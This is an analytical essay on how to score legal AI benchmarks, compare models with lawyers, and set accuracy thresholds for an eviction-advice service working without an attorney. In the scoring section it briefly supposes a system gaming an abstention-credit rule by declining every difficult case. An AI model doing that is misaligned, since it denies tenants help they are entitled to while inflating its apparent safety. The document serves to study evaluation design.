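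Scores on Legal Research Bench, which tests open-ended research into US law, are easier to compare over time. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain at Vals AI, with an all-pass rate of 55.77 percent, or 116 correct answers out of 208. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each had one fewer correct answer, for 55.29 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, which led the 13 models in the original paper, scores 43.75 percent there, so the best score has risen by 12 points. Family law, where many people have no lawyer, is still the weakest field, with an average score of 15.9 percent and a best score of 45.5 percent.

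### How small error rates add up

LAB scores are lower partly because its rubrics are much longer. LAB has about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks, or 60 per task, while Legal Research Bench averages about nine per question.

Suppose a system meets each criterion with probability p, and that missing one makes it no more likely to miss another. Its chance of meeting all n criteria is then p multiplied by itself n times:

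all-pass rate = pⁿ = 0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

A model that met 96.3 percent of criteria would fully pass about 10 percent of tasks if its misses fell at random. Gemini 4 Argon met that share of criteria but passed 27 percent of tasks, which suggests that its misses cluster. If the 120 private tasks also average 60 criteria, it missed about 266 of 7,200 criteria. About 32 tasks had no misses and the other 88 averaged three each, whereas an even spread would put about two in every task.

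We should expect failures to cluster, because criteria overlap. In LAB's example about the sale of a software company, Grupen and colleagues wrote four to nine criteria for each planted legal issue, so a system that never opens the relevant contract may miss all the criteria for that issue. Rubrics also vary in length, which would raise the all-pass rate even if failures were independent. *RRSI* (2026), a study of ways to improve AI agents, used 160 LAB tasks with 20 to 100 criteria each. If a system had a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass 47 percent of 20-criterion tasks and 2 percent of 100-criterion tasks, so the shorter tasks would raise the average pass rate.

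The criterion pass rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a system completes. With 266 misses, Gemini 4 Argon could have failed all 120 tasks, or it could have passed 96 percent of them if all the misses fell in five tasks. Geng and Liu (2026) report a real example in *Parthenon Law*. They gave four models a set of legal checklists and checking tools and ran each on all 1,251 tasks in their copy of LAB. GPT-5.5 went from passing 79.8 percent of criteria to 89.9 percent, and from completing 47 tasks to 137. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 82.8 to 90.2 percent of criteria but completed only two more tasks, 150 instead of 148.

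By the same formula, a system would need to meet 99.91 percent of criteria to pass 95 percent of 60-criterion tasks if failures were independent. That is one miss in about 1,170 criteria, whereas Gemini 4 Argon misses one in 27. Clustered failures would lower the requirement, but clustering can't be relied on to close a gap that large.

Rubric length also affects what an all-pass rate means. In the original Legal Research Bench results, Drozdov and colleagues found that models fully passed 41.8 percent of questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2 percent of those with 13 or more. Harder questions may need longer rubrics, but splitting one criterion into two also gives the system an extra way to fail. A regulator who demanded "95 percent all-pass" without first settling the rubrics would leave most of the decision to whoever wrote them.

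### When the judge makes the mistake

Marking errors compound when a task passes only if every criterion is marked as met. Suppose a system's work is flawless, but the judge wrongly fails 1 percent of the criteria. The chance of passing a 60-criterion task is then 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, so a perfect system would appear to fail nearly half its assignments. For flawless work to pass 95 percent of the time, the judge could wrongly fail only about one criterion in 1,170.

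Current automated judges are not close to that. GPT-5.4, the judge for Legal Research Bench, wrongly failed 7.0 percent of all the items in the check against attorneys. The attorneys had passed 67.7 percent of the items, so the judge failed about one in ten of those. If such errors were independent, a flawless answer would pass all nine items on a rubric only 37 percent of the time. In practice GPT-5.4 did much better, reaching the attorneys' verdict on 86.7 percent of whole answers, nearly the same as its 87.4 percent agreement on single items. Its errors evidently cluster too, perhaps on answers that are hard to grade. But this check covered only 45 answers, and about one verdict in eight was still wrong.

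Wrong passes are more dangerous when no attorney will review the work. The same judge passed about 17 percent of the items that attorneys had failed. If an answer's only fault is a wrong filing date, one mistaken mark may be enough to pass the whole answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist, measured against marks known to be correct. This would suit the eviction service from the earlier sections, because an overall error rate wouldn't show whether a judge was excellent at spotting the wrong form but poor at counting court days.

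A benchmark with two judges needs a rule for when they disagree. If each judge wrongly fails 1 percent of satisfied criteria, independently of the other, and every criterion needs both judges' approval, flawless work on a 60-criterion task passes 30 percent of the time. If either judge's approval is enough, it passes 99 percent of the time, but more defective work also passes. LAB averages the two judges' task pass rates, which would give 55 percent in this example. For its November board, Vals AI also began averaging the judges' marks on individual criteria instead of requiring both to pass, which raises the criterion pass rate for the same work.

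If a developer uses automated judges to grade the test that decides whether a system may work alone, a lawyer should review every criterion the judges disagree on and a sample of those they agree on.

### The case for all-pass scoring, and against it

Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete." A missed risk could change the deal's economics or surface after it closes. Drozdov and colleagues share Hagan's concern that a partly correct answer may read as sound while omitting a critical point.

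Both arguments are stronger when nobody reviews the work. A supervising attorney can fill the gaps in a draft that meets 57 of 60 criteria, but a tenant who relies on the same draft can't tell that anything is missing. Partial credit is therefore a poor measure of whether a system can work without a lawyer, though it is a reasonable measure of how useful the system is to one.

Failed answers often miss something important. Legal Research Bench gives each criterion one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues found that about 41 percent of failed answers missed a three-point criterion. Many of the others lacked a required statute or controlling authority.

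The main objection to all-pass scoring is that it treats every criterion as equally important. LAB's criteria include formatting as well as deadlines and dollar amounts, so a badly arranged heading can fail an assignment just as a missed deadline can. Legal Research Bench has less of this problem because its attorneys included only elements that a correct answer must contain.

Geng and Liu sorted failed criteria by cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the added checklists, failed 17.2 percent of all criteria. Faults in the form of the finished document accounted for 1.6 percentage points of this, missing facts or parties for 3.8, and numbers or dates for 2.8. Formatting therefore explains less than a tenth of the missed criteria, and most of the rest is substance. But under an all-pass rule a single trivial miss fails the whole task, and these figures count criteria rather than tasks, so they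 don't show how many tasks failed for formatting alone.

All-pass scoring also gives developers little information about a model's progress. A model that scores zero may be useless, or it may miss a single criterion every time. Artificial Analysis now publishes a near-pass rate, which counts answers that miss no more than one or two criteria. Developers can use it to judge how close a model is to finishing the work, but it shouldn't count toward permission to work alone, because the one criterion an answer misses could be the deadline.

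### Weights, fatal errors and credit for declining

A marking scheme can give more points to the more important criteria. In its test of language models, the Australian law firm Allens (2025) marked answers out of ten, with up to five points for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The drawback is that the points are added together, so an answer can make up for some of the marks it loses on substance by being clear.

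Weights can make a single failure decisive, but only if they are very unequal. Suppose the rubric has W points in total and the pass mark is a fraction c of them. Missing one criterion of weight w fails an otherwise perfect answer only if

w > (1 − c) × W

If an answer is marked out of 120 points and the pass mark is 90 percent, getting the filing deadline wrong would fail the answer on its own only if the deadline were worth more than 12 points. When each criterion is worth one to three points, missing a single criterion can't fail an answer.

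A score with no explicit weights still has implicit ones. *RRSI* pools the criteria from all its LAB tasks, so a task with a long rubric counts for more. If a system meets 10 of 20 criteria on one task and all 100 on another, the pooled score is 92 percent, while the average of the two task scores is 75 percent. For the eviction service, pooling would give the most weight to the tenants whose cases happened to have the longest checklists.

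Another approach is to fail a task for any error on the short list of unacceptable errors described earlier. Artificial Analysis does this for material hallucinations, giving a task no credit if the finished document contains an invented or unsupported claim that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0 percent of criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but scored only 8.9 percent because its documents averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law 6.2.

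This exposes a weakness in ordinary rubrics, which mostly list what an answer should contain. A system that includes everything on the list but adds a false statement may lose no points. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning outside law, deducts points for wrong moves in a plan. Scores can fall below zero because a floor would hide the behavior the test is meant to catch.

Legal Research Bench combines all-pass scoring with a fatal-error rule for citations, as its question about the refrigerated trailers shows. Drozdov and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority, so it failed. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one criterion, so it also failed. A lawyer could probably have fixed either answer in a few minutes.

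For the eviction service, the fatal errors might be a filing date that is too late, the wrong court, an invented authority, a false statement in the tenant's name, and an admission that gives away the defense. Judges are less likely to fail good work by mistake with a list of five errors than with a rubric of 60 items. If a judge wrongly reports each of the five errors 1 percent of the time, flawless work still passes about 95 percent of the time. The list will not include every disastrous mistake, so judges should be able to fail an answer for an error nobody foresaw, as long as they explain why in writing.

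Neither weights nor fatal errors give a system any reason to decline a case it can't handle. If a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, guessing is always the better strategy. Testers can change this by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and minus k points for a wrong answer. A system that is correct with probability p then does better by answering only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (k + 1)

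If a wrong answer costs 19 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 95 percent likely to be right.

Such a penalty can change how models compare. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports results for two older models on a general knowledge test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 percent of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 percent, but they scored 13 and 10. Those scores fit a rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Gemini's lead shrank from 11 points to three because it guessed more often when it didn't know.

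A system can exploit this rule by declining anything difficult. Testers should therefore report how many cases the system accepted, and give credit for a handover only if the tenant leaves with a safe filing date and somewhere to get help.

### One answer under each rule

Suppose the service prepares a tenant's answer form and instructions, and the rubric has 20 criteria. Four are worth three points, ten are worth two and six are worth one, for a total of 38 points. The service's only mistake is treating a day when the court was open as a holiday, so it gives a filing date one court day too late.

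The table compares this answer with two alternatives. In one, the date is right but a heading is in the wrong place, so the answer misses a one-point criterion. In the other, the service can't confirm the court's holidays, so it doesn't prepare the form. It gives the tenant the earliest possible deadline and sends them to a self-help center that day, meeting four criteria worth eight points.

| Rule | Late filing date | Misplaced heading | Safe handover |
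|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion pass rate | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| All-pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Severity weights, pass mark 90% | 92%, pass | 97%, pass | 21%, fail |
| Fatal errors, then the same weights | Fail | Pass | Fail, but no fatal error |
| +1 if safe to use, 0 if handed over, −19 if unsafe | −19 | +1 | 0 |

Under the severity weights, an answer that could lead to the tenant losing their home passes. The all-pass rule fails that answer, but it also fails the one with the misplaced heading, which any court clerk would accept. Checking for fatal errors fails the first answer and passes the second, but the safe handover still fails. Only the last rule ranks all three sensibly, and it depends on judges having identified the unsafe answer.

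The testers could count safe answers, safe handovers and unsafe answers separately instead of combining them into one score. Imagine two services that each receive 200 ordinary cases. The first completes 180 safely, hands over 14 and gives six tenants unsafe answers. The second completes 150 safely, hands over 49 and gives one tenant an unsafe answer. If every safe answer also meets the full rubric, the first service has the higher all-pass rate, 90 percent to 75. If each safe answer earns one point and each unsafe answer loses 19, the second service scores higher, 131 points to 66.

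## Comparing AI systems with human lawyers

Six unsafe answers in 200 eviction cases is hard to judge without a lawyer baseline, which is the score of human lawyers on the same tasks. If housing lawyers would give 12 unsafe answers, the service would halve the number of tenants who receive dangerous advice, but if they would give only one, it would multiply that number by six.

A baseline can also reveal faults in the test. If experienced lawyers miss a third of the criteria, either lawyers make many mistakes or the criteria include things that good lawyers leave out. Someone has to read the lawyers' answers to find out which.

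### Which lawyer to compare with

Lawyers differ so much that the choice of lawyer can decide the result of a comparison. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared the language models with only one junior lawyer, a limitation it acknowledges, so a gap in that lawyer's knowledge could have changed the whole finding.

A specialist who has defended evictions for 20 years shows how good the work can be. Few tenants get such a lawyer, so requiring AI systems to match one would exclude systems that are much better than the help tenants have now. An average practitioner is closer to what a paying client can expect. But the average housing lawyer is a different standard from the average California lawyer, who may never have read a three-day notice.

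The state already lets newly licensed lawyers take a tenant's case alone, so their performance is a natural minimum standard for letting an AI system do the same. But that permission rests partly on duties that a test of answers can't measure, and many new lawyers have a senior colleague to ask.

The last comparison is with the help the person would otherwise get, which may be none. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond to the lawsuit, so for the rest, the court's own check is the main protection against a bad claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court attorneys spend about four minutes per case verifying more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers. In 4 percent, a major defect, such as an expired time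 limit for suing, should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the judgment should have been smaller. A system that helped people respond to these lawsuits could perform well below the average lawyer and still leave them better off.

An AI system can be worse than no help at all if it confidently gives a tenant a wrong date and the tenant doesn't call the court as a result. A cheap system may also attract people who would otherwise have gotten a lawyer through legal aid. The most useful test of an AI service for tenants facing eviction would compare it with both average housing lawyers and tenants using whatever help they can find.

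### The first Vals report

The best-known lawyer baselines come from the Vals Legal AI Reports. In the first, from February 2025, Vals AI compared four legal products with lawyers on seven types of task. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Cognia Law, an outsourcing company, recruited independent lawyers of average ability with suitable skills. The lawyers had two weeks, worked without generative AI and received the same instructions as the products. They believed the work came from an ordinary client. An automated grader checked each answer for required elements.

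| Task | Lawyers | Best product | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% | +26.9 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | Harvey Assistant, 94.8% | +24.7 |
| Analyzing court transcripts | 53.7% | Harvey Assistant, 77.8% | +24.1 |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | Harvey Assistant, 75.1% | +4.0 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | Harvey Assistant, 80.2% | 0 |
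| Redlining (editing contracts) | 79.7% | Harvey Assistant, 65.0% | −14.7 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% | −14.9 |

AI's lead on data extraction is small enough that it could be due to chance. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points, which is larger than the lead. Using the best score from four products also favors AI. The redlining figure is uncertain because the report's text gives Harvey Assistant 59.4 percent instead of 65.0, but the lawyers scored higher than either figure.

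The three largest leads are unlikely to be due to chance, but part of them reflects how lawyers write. One question asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could, but left out that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem first. All the products' answers included this. A client about to terminate the contract would need to know it, but a colleague who only wanted a quick answer might not. The lawyers didn't know who would read their work, and the fuller answer scored higher.

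The lawyers' advantage in redlining came from work that looks easy. Given a license agreement with one new clause marked as a change, the lawyers found the clause and explained its effect. Harvey Assistant also found it but reported changes that nobody had made. Vincent AI couldn't distinguish the old text from the new.

### The lawyers who lost at legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research followed in October 2025. It used 200 questions about US law, one of which Vals AI discarded because of an error. A US law firm supplied lawyers who had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions. The report compared their answers with those of Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, as they were in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing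 who or what had written it.

Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) for 40 percent, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear and ready to share) for 10 percent. Overall, the four products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Every product scored higher than the lawyers on all three criteria. ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy, at 80 percent, but scored six points lower than their average on authoritativeness.

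These percentages are averages of partial marks, and under the weights an answer that was wrong in substance could in principle earn half the points. The lawyers also had fewer zeros than the products, which matters for unsupervised work because a completely wrong answer is usually worse than a correct one that lacks detail. However, the products' zeros include seven cases where Counsel Stack or Midpage returned nothing because of a technical fault, which is less serious than a wrong answer because it doesn't mislead anyone.

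Two questions show how differently the lawyers and products failed. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave a short answer without analyzing the exceptions and scored 18 percent, while the products scored 80 to 100 percent. Asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers recognized a securities question and scored 100 percent. The products scored between 3 and 80 percent, and some treated it as a real estate question. A client would find it harder to detect an answer about the wrong field of law than a thin one.

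Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they won by an average of nine. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the products, but the actual lead was between five and nine. The margins therefore can't be simple averages of the same scores, and the overall scores are safer to rely on.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, although ChatGPT's did not fall. The lawyers and the AI systems all struggled with the one question classed as a 50-state survey. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources. A single question can't establish how well any of them handle such surveys, and Vals AI expects that a workflow built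 to search each state's law would do much better.

The largest research vendors were missing from the Vals AI benchmark. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* quotes a news report that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that vLex withdrew before publication. Vals AI allowed any vendor, but not the lawyers, to withdraw before publication, which tends to raise the published AI scores because a vendor with a bad result has the most reason to leave. The absences make the benchmark a poor guide to AI research tools in general, though they don't undermine the finding that some products beat these lawyers.

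A more important objection for autonomy, raised in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, is that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. Law firm clients often receive work that a partner has reviewed, so the study may have compared AI with lawyers' first drafts.

The comparison is also aging, because both the products and lawyers' own use of AI have moved on since July 2025.

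### How GPT-4's percentile fell

The most famous comparison of AI with lawyers, or aspiring lawyers, comes from the bar exam. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68 percent for the average student, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts. They calculated a total score of about 297 out of 400; 270 is enough to pass in nearly all the states that use the exam.

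Researchers disagreed about GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. The exam's publisher releases no official percentiles, and the original researchers' estimate was consistent with figures from a February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Eric Martinez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of real test-takers, and that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. His reanalysis estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among people who passed, it would rank just below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the written parts.

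The same bar exam result can rank differently against February and July test takers. The Bar Examiner's *2025 First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters from ABA-Approved Law Schools* (2026) lists 108 graduates of those schools who took the exam in Alabama in February 2025. Half were repeat takers, and half of the 108 failed. In July, when most were taking it for the first time, 85 of 367 failed, or 23 percent. Someone who barely passed would therefore have beaten about half of the February group but less than a quarter of the July group.

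The written score was also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by state bars, which the bars say are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect ones. Official graders use detailed guidelines and practice on the same sample essays until their marks agree. Without those guidelines and that practice, it is hard to know where GPT-4's essays would have ranked.

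Newer models have made the multiple-choice part much less informative. The legal AI vendor Descrybe tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 questions and reported in *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) that each missed between 13 and 23. At GPT-4's error rate, a model would have missed about 49.

The bar exam doesn't test most of the work in the tenant's case. It supplies the facts, asks about general principles instead of one state's eviction rules, and doesn't require dealing with a client or court clerk or searching for current law. A strong section can also make up for a weak one, and GPT-4 passed despite getting about 35 percent of the torts questions wrong. The exam works reasonably well for people because a candidate has usually spent seven years in higher education and has abilities that the exam doesn't measure,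 but a model can earn the same score without them.

### Lawyers who work with AI

Controlled trials have mostly tested whether AI helps people do legal work. The first randomized trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it helped, the weakest students benefited most. Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), students used either Vincent AI or OpenAI's o1-preview. Both tools significantly improved the quality of their work and raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50 to 130 percent.

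A trial published in April 2026 involved about 100 law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after the researchers took the AI away. A lawyer who takes a baseline test without AI may therefore still be benefiting from earlier use of it.

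Testers also need to measure how the AI does alone to learn whether it can work without a lawyer. Worledge and colleagues did this in their study of default judgments. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 debt cases using a checklist, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, received recommendations from an AI assistant, with supporting quotations from the case file. Averaged across the seven legal requirements, accuracy was about 88 percent for students alone, 93 percent for the AI alone and 94 percent for students with the AI.

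Human review added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The student reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but missed some and added a few of their own. The AI alone was right 93 percent of the time about whether the requested judgment matched the original complaint, compared with 91 percent for the students with AI. Court attorneys with months of practice might improve accuracy more, although they would normally have less than half as much time as the students.

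Results from other fields suggest that human review can lower performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of the two working separately. Where the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

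This is the best empirical argument for removing the attorney from some tasks, but it concerns average performance. A reviewer who makes several good answers worse may still be worth having if they catch a bad answer that would lead to a tenant losing their home. The eviction test should therefore compare the system alone, lawyers alone, and lawyers reviewing the system's work, and count the unsafe answers from each.

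### A benchmark without lawyers

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has no published lawyer baseline, and the November leaderboard at Vals AI ranks 44 models and no people. The top model's 27 percent all-pass rate on LAB could therefore be far below what lawyers would achieve, or above it. Drozdov and colleagues' published results for Legal Research Bench also cover only models.

It is hard to guess how often human lawyers would fully pass LAB tasks because the rubrics are so long. Geng and Liu give a median of 57 criteria per task. An associate who met 98 percent of the criteria would fully pass only about 32 percent of tasks with 57 criteria if the misses fell at random. In the first Vals report, which used different tasks, lawyers supplied only 50 to 80 percent of the required elements. Lawyers who met that share of the criteria on LAB would fully pass almost no tasks.

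The low scores therefore don't show that AI is worse than lawyers at this work. An equally low human score wouldn't show that the AI is ready to work alone either, because Grupen and colleagues designed the tasks to produce drafts for review, and law firms don't normally send an associate's first draft to the client. If a system is meant to replace the whole process, its output should be compared with the document the firm sends out after the partner has corrected it.

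Some newer tests instead use lawyers' work as the answer key. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes ContractBench, an October 2026 test that scores 350 contract reviews against edits by five attorneys. The scores show how closely a system follows those attorneys. But a system can't outscore the lawyers on a test like this, and it may lose points for a better edit that none of them made.

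A modest human baseline for LAB would be affordable. If a task takes an associate eight hours, 30 randomly chosen tasks would take 240 hours, plus partners' review time. The lawyers should have the same files and research tools as the system. Drozdov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 fully answered 42.9 percent of their research questions with search tools and 8.7 percent without them, so unequal access to tools could easily determine the result.

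### When every client gets the same mistake

Suppose the eviction service performs as well as the average housing lawyer. Tenants who would otherwise have had a worse lawyer, or none, gain from using it, and those who would have had a better one lose. The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed.

Suppose a notice rule that affects 10,000 tenants a year changes. A thousand lawyers each advise ten of these tenants, and each lawyer has a 2 percent chance of missing the change. If they miss it independently, about 20 lawyers will give wrong advice to about 200 tenants. A single AI system advising all the tenants, with the same 2 percent chance of missing the change, will usually harm nobody, but one time in 50 it will give all 10,000 wrong advice. The expected number of harmed tenants is 200 in both cases.

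These risks aren't equally acceptable, even if their averages are equal. Courts and legal aid offices can help 200 tenants undo a mistake, but not 10,000 at once. Disagreement among lawyers can also expose an error, while a system that gives everyone the same wrong answer provides no such warning. Landlords' lawyers could exploit a repeated error if they noticed it.

Law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. Its lowest grade was in administrative law. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a leading decision on when courts defer to government agencies, after the model's training data ended. A student who missed the change would have hurt only one grade, but anyone who relied on o3's training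 alone for this point risked getting the same outdated law.

Lawyers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Lawyers attend the same seminars and copy the same forms, and an outdated handout can mislead a whole office. Once somebody discovers a mistake in a shared AI system, the developer can correct it for everyone and use the records to find the tenants who received bad advice. Nobody can easily do that for 20 lawyers who don't know they are wrong. How much this helps the tenants depends on whether somebody discovers the mistake before their deadlines.

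Matching the average lawyer's error rate is therefore not enough for a system that serves thousands of people. The testers should also sort the unsafe answers by cause and repeat each failed case with different names, dates and wording. If the service's six unsafe answers came from six unrelated slips, each tenant's risk is about 3 percent. If all six came from miscounting the same court holiday, most tenants face a lower risk, but the service may fail nearly everyone whose deadline runs across that holiday.

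## Where to set the threshold for working alone

Suppose the tests show that the eviction service gives unsafe answers to 3 percent of tenants, about the same rate as housing lawyers. A regulator can't decide from these results alone whether 3 percent is low enough to remove the attorney, because that also depends on how much harm the mistakes cause, what tenants would do without the service, and how many mistakes a reviewing lawyer would catch. The regulator could weigh the good advice against the bad, compare the service with one that a lawyer checks, ask a panel of experts for a pass mark, or use lawyers' own performance as the standard. These methods can produce very different thresholds.

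### Weighing good advice against bad

Bonardi and Branting propose a simple cost-benefit rule with four quantities:

- U is the number of unrepresented litigants who would use the system;
- A is the average value to a user of correct advice;
- B is the average cost to a user of incorrect advice;
- α (alpha) is the system's accuracy, the share of its advice that is correct.

The total benefit is U × A × α, and the total harm is U × B × (1 − α). The regulator should allow the system if the benefit is larger. U appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

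αA > (1 − α)B, or α > B / (A + B)

If the harm from wrong advice (B) equals the benefit of correct advice (A), the system needs to be right more than half the time. If the harm is twice the benefit (B = 2A), the threshold is about 0.67. Bonardi and Branting work out only these two cases, but a tenant who loses a home may lose far more than a good answer is usually worth. If B is 99 times A, the threshold is 0.99.

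The rule can also be used in reverse to check a proposed pass mark. In the same article, Bonardi and Branting give two example minimums, 0.95 for a system that predicts court decisions and 90 percent for one that interviews users. If these are treated as accuracy rates, the first would make sense if wrong advice did 19 times as much harm as correct advice did good, and the second if it did nine times as much.

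One difficulty is choosing a value for α, which must be the probability that the advice is correct. Bonardi and Branting use "accuracy" as an umbrella term for several measures, including Bleu, which scores how closely a generated text resembles a reference text. A tenant's answer form could closely match the reference text and still contain the wrong rent. The value of α should also come from tests that use tenants' own messages.

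The rule covers only advice that a person then acts on. Bonardi and Branting exclude systems that can alter someone's legal status without that person doing anything, so a service that filed the tenant's answer by itself might fall outside the rule.

### Putting figures on A and B

Bonardi and Branting describe three levels of rigor. At the strict level, the regulator calculates A and B from data. For A, the regulator could start from evidence such as a randomized experiment they cite from New York City's housing court, in which having a lawyer greatly improved low-income tenants' outcomes regardless of the merits of their cases. But that experiment measured the effect of full representation, which is worth more than advice. B is harder to measure, because no researcher could ethically give tenants wrong deadlines to see what happens. The data would have to come from mistakes that systems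 had already made, and the tenants who received bad advice might differ from the others in ways that also affected their cases.

At the moderate level, the regulator estimates A and B and considers the best and worst cases. Suppose correct advice on an eviction is worth between $1,000 and $3,000, and wrong advice costs between $5,000 and $50,000. The most favorable combination gives a threshold of 5,000 / 8,000, or 62.5 percent, and the least favorable gives 50,000 / 51,000, or 98 percent. The estimates narrow the range only a little, and the regulator still has to decide how cautious to be.

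Bonardi and Branting suggest using lawyers' market fees to estimate A. Oddly, higher fees would then lower the accuracy required of AI. This makes some sense because more people go without help when lawyers are expensive, but a fee is a poor measure of what a tenant gains by keeping a home.

At the loose level, the provider discloses the system's accuracy and nobody has to calculate costs and benefits. Bonardi and Branting accept that this can't justify any particular threshold, but they think it is better than no disclosure and would let providers show regulators that they can measure accuracy.

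Disclosing a tool's error rate helps a regulator more than it helps a tenant. A tenant who learns that 3 percent of answers are wrong still doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. A subcommittee document from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) argues that people without lawyers need to hear about a tool's limitations in plain language, when those limitations matter. It also warns that when a court overstates a tool's reliability, users trust the tool too much and its errors do more harm. A message such as "We couldn't confirm when you received the papers, so file by Monday to be safe" would help the tenant more than an accuracy figure on the opening screen.

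### What the accuracy rule leaves out

A threshold based on the average loss can allow ruinous errors. Suppose 1,000 tenants use a service that is 97 percent accurate, and correct advice is worth $1,000 to each tenant. Of the 30 wrong answers, 29 cost the tenant $500 each, and one leads to the loss of a home, a $60,000 loss. The average wrong answer costs about $2,483, which puts the threshold at 71 percent. A system with 75 percent accuracy and the same mix of errors would pass, even though it would give 250 wrong answers and about eight tenants would lose their homes.

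In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves more generally that under any weighted average of scores, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on the part that matters most. Lonkar therefore sets a separate maximum rate for each critical type of error, which a high overall score can't offset. For the eviction service, the regulator might require that no more than one tenant in 1,000 receives a filing date that is too late, however accurate the rest of the advice is.

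The accuracy rule also assumes that people who don't use the system get nothing of value. In reality, a tenant might visit a court self-help center, call legal aid or pay an unlicensed "eviction consultant". If S is the average value of whatever the tenant would otherwise do, the service is an improvement only when

αA − (1 − α)B > S, or α > (B + S) / (A + B)

When B = 2A, the threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent if the tenant would otherwise get help worth 0.4A. It falls from 67 to 50 percent if the tenant would otherwise pay a consultant whose bad advice does harm worth 0.5A. A county with a good self-help center should therefore set a higher threshold for the same software than a county that offers no help.

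A regulator also can't assume that A is large. Escher and colleagues argue that advocates of chatbots need evidence that people are better off with them than with no help. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used about 2.8 million federal civil filings to study what happened after generative AI became widely available. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, but the study found no evidence that they won more often. Courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI drafting. Easier drafting may have brought in weak cases that nobody would otherwise have filed, so this doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. The findings are also about plaintiffs in federal court and may not apply to tenants facing eviction, who are defendants and have to respond.

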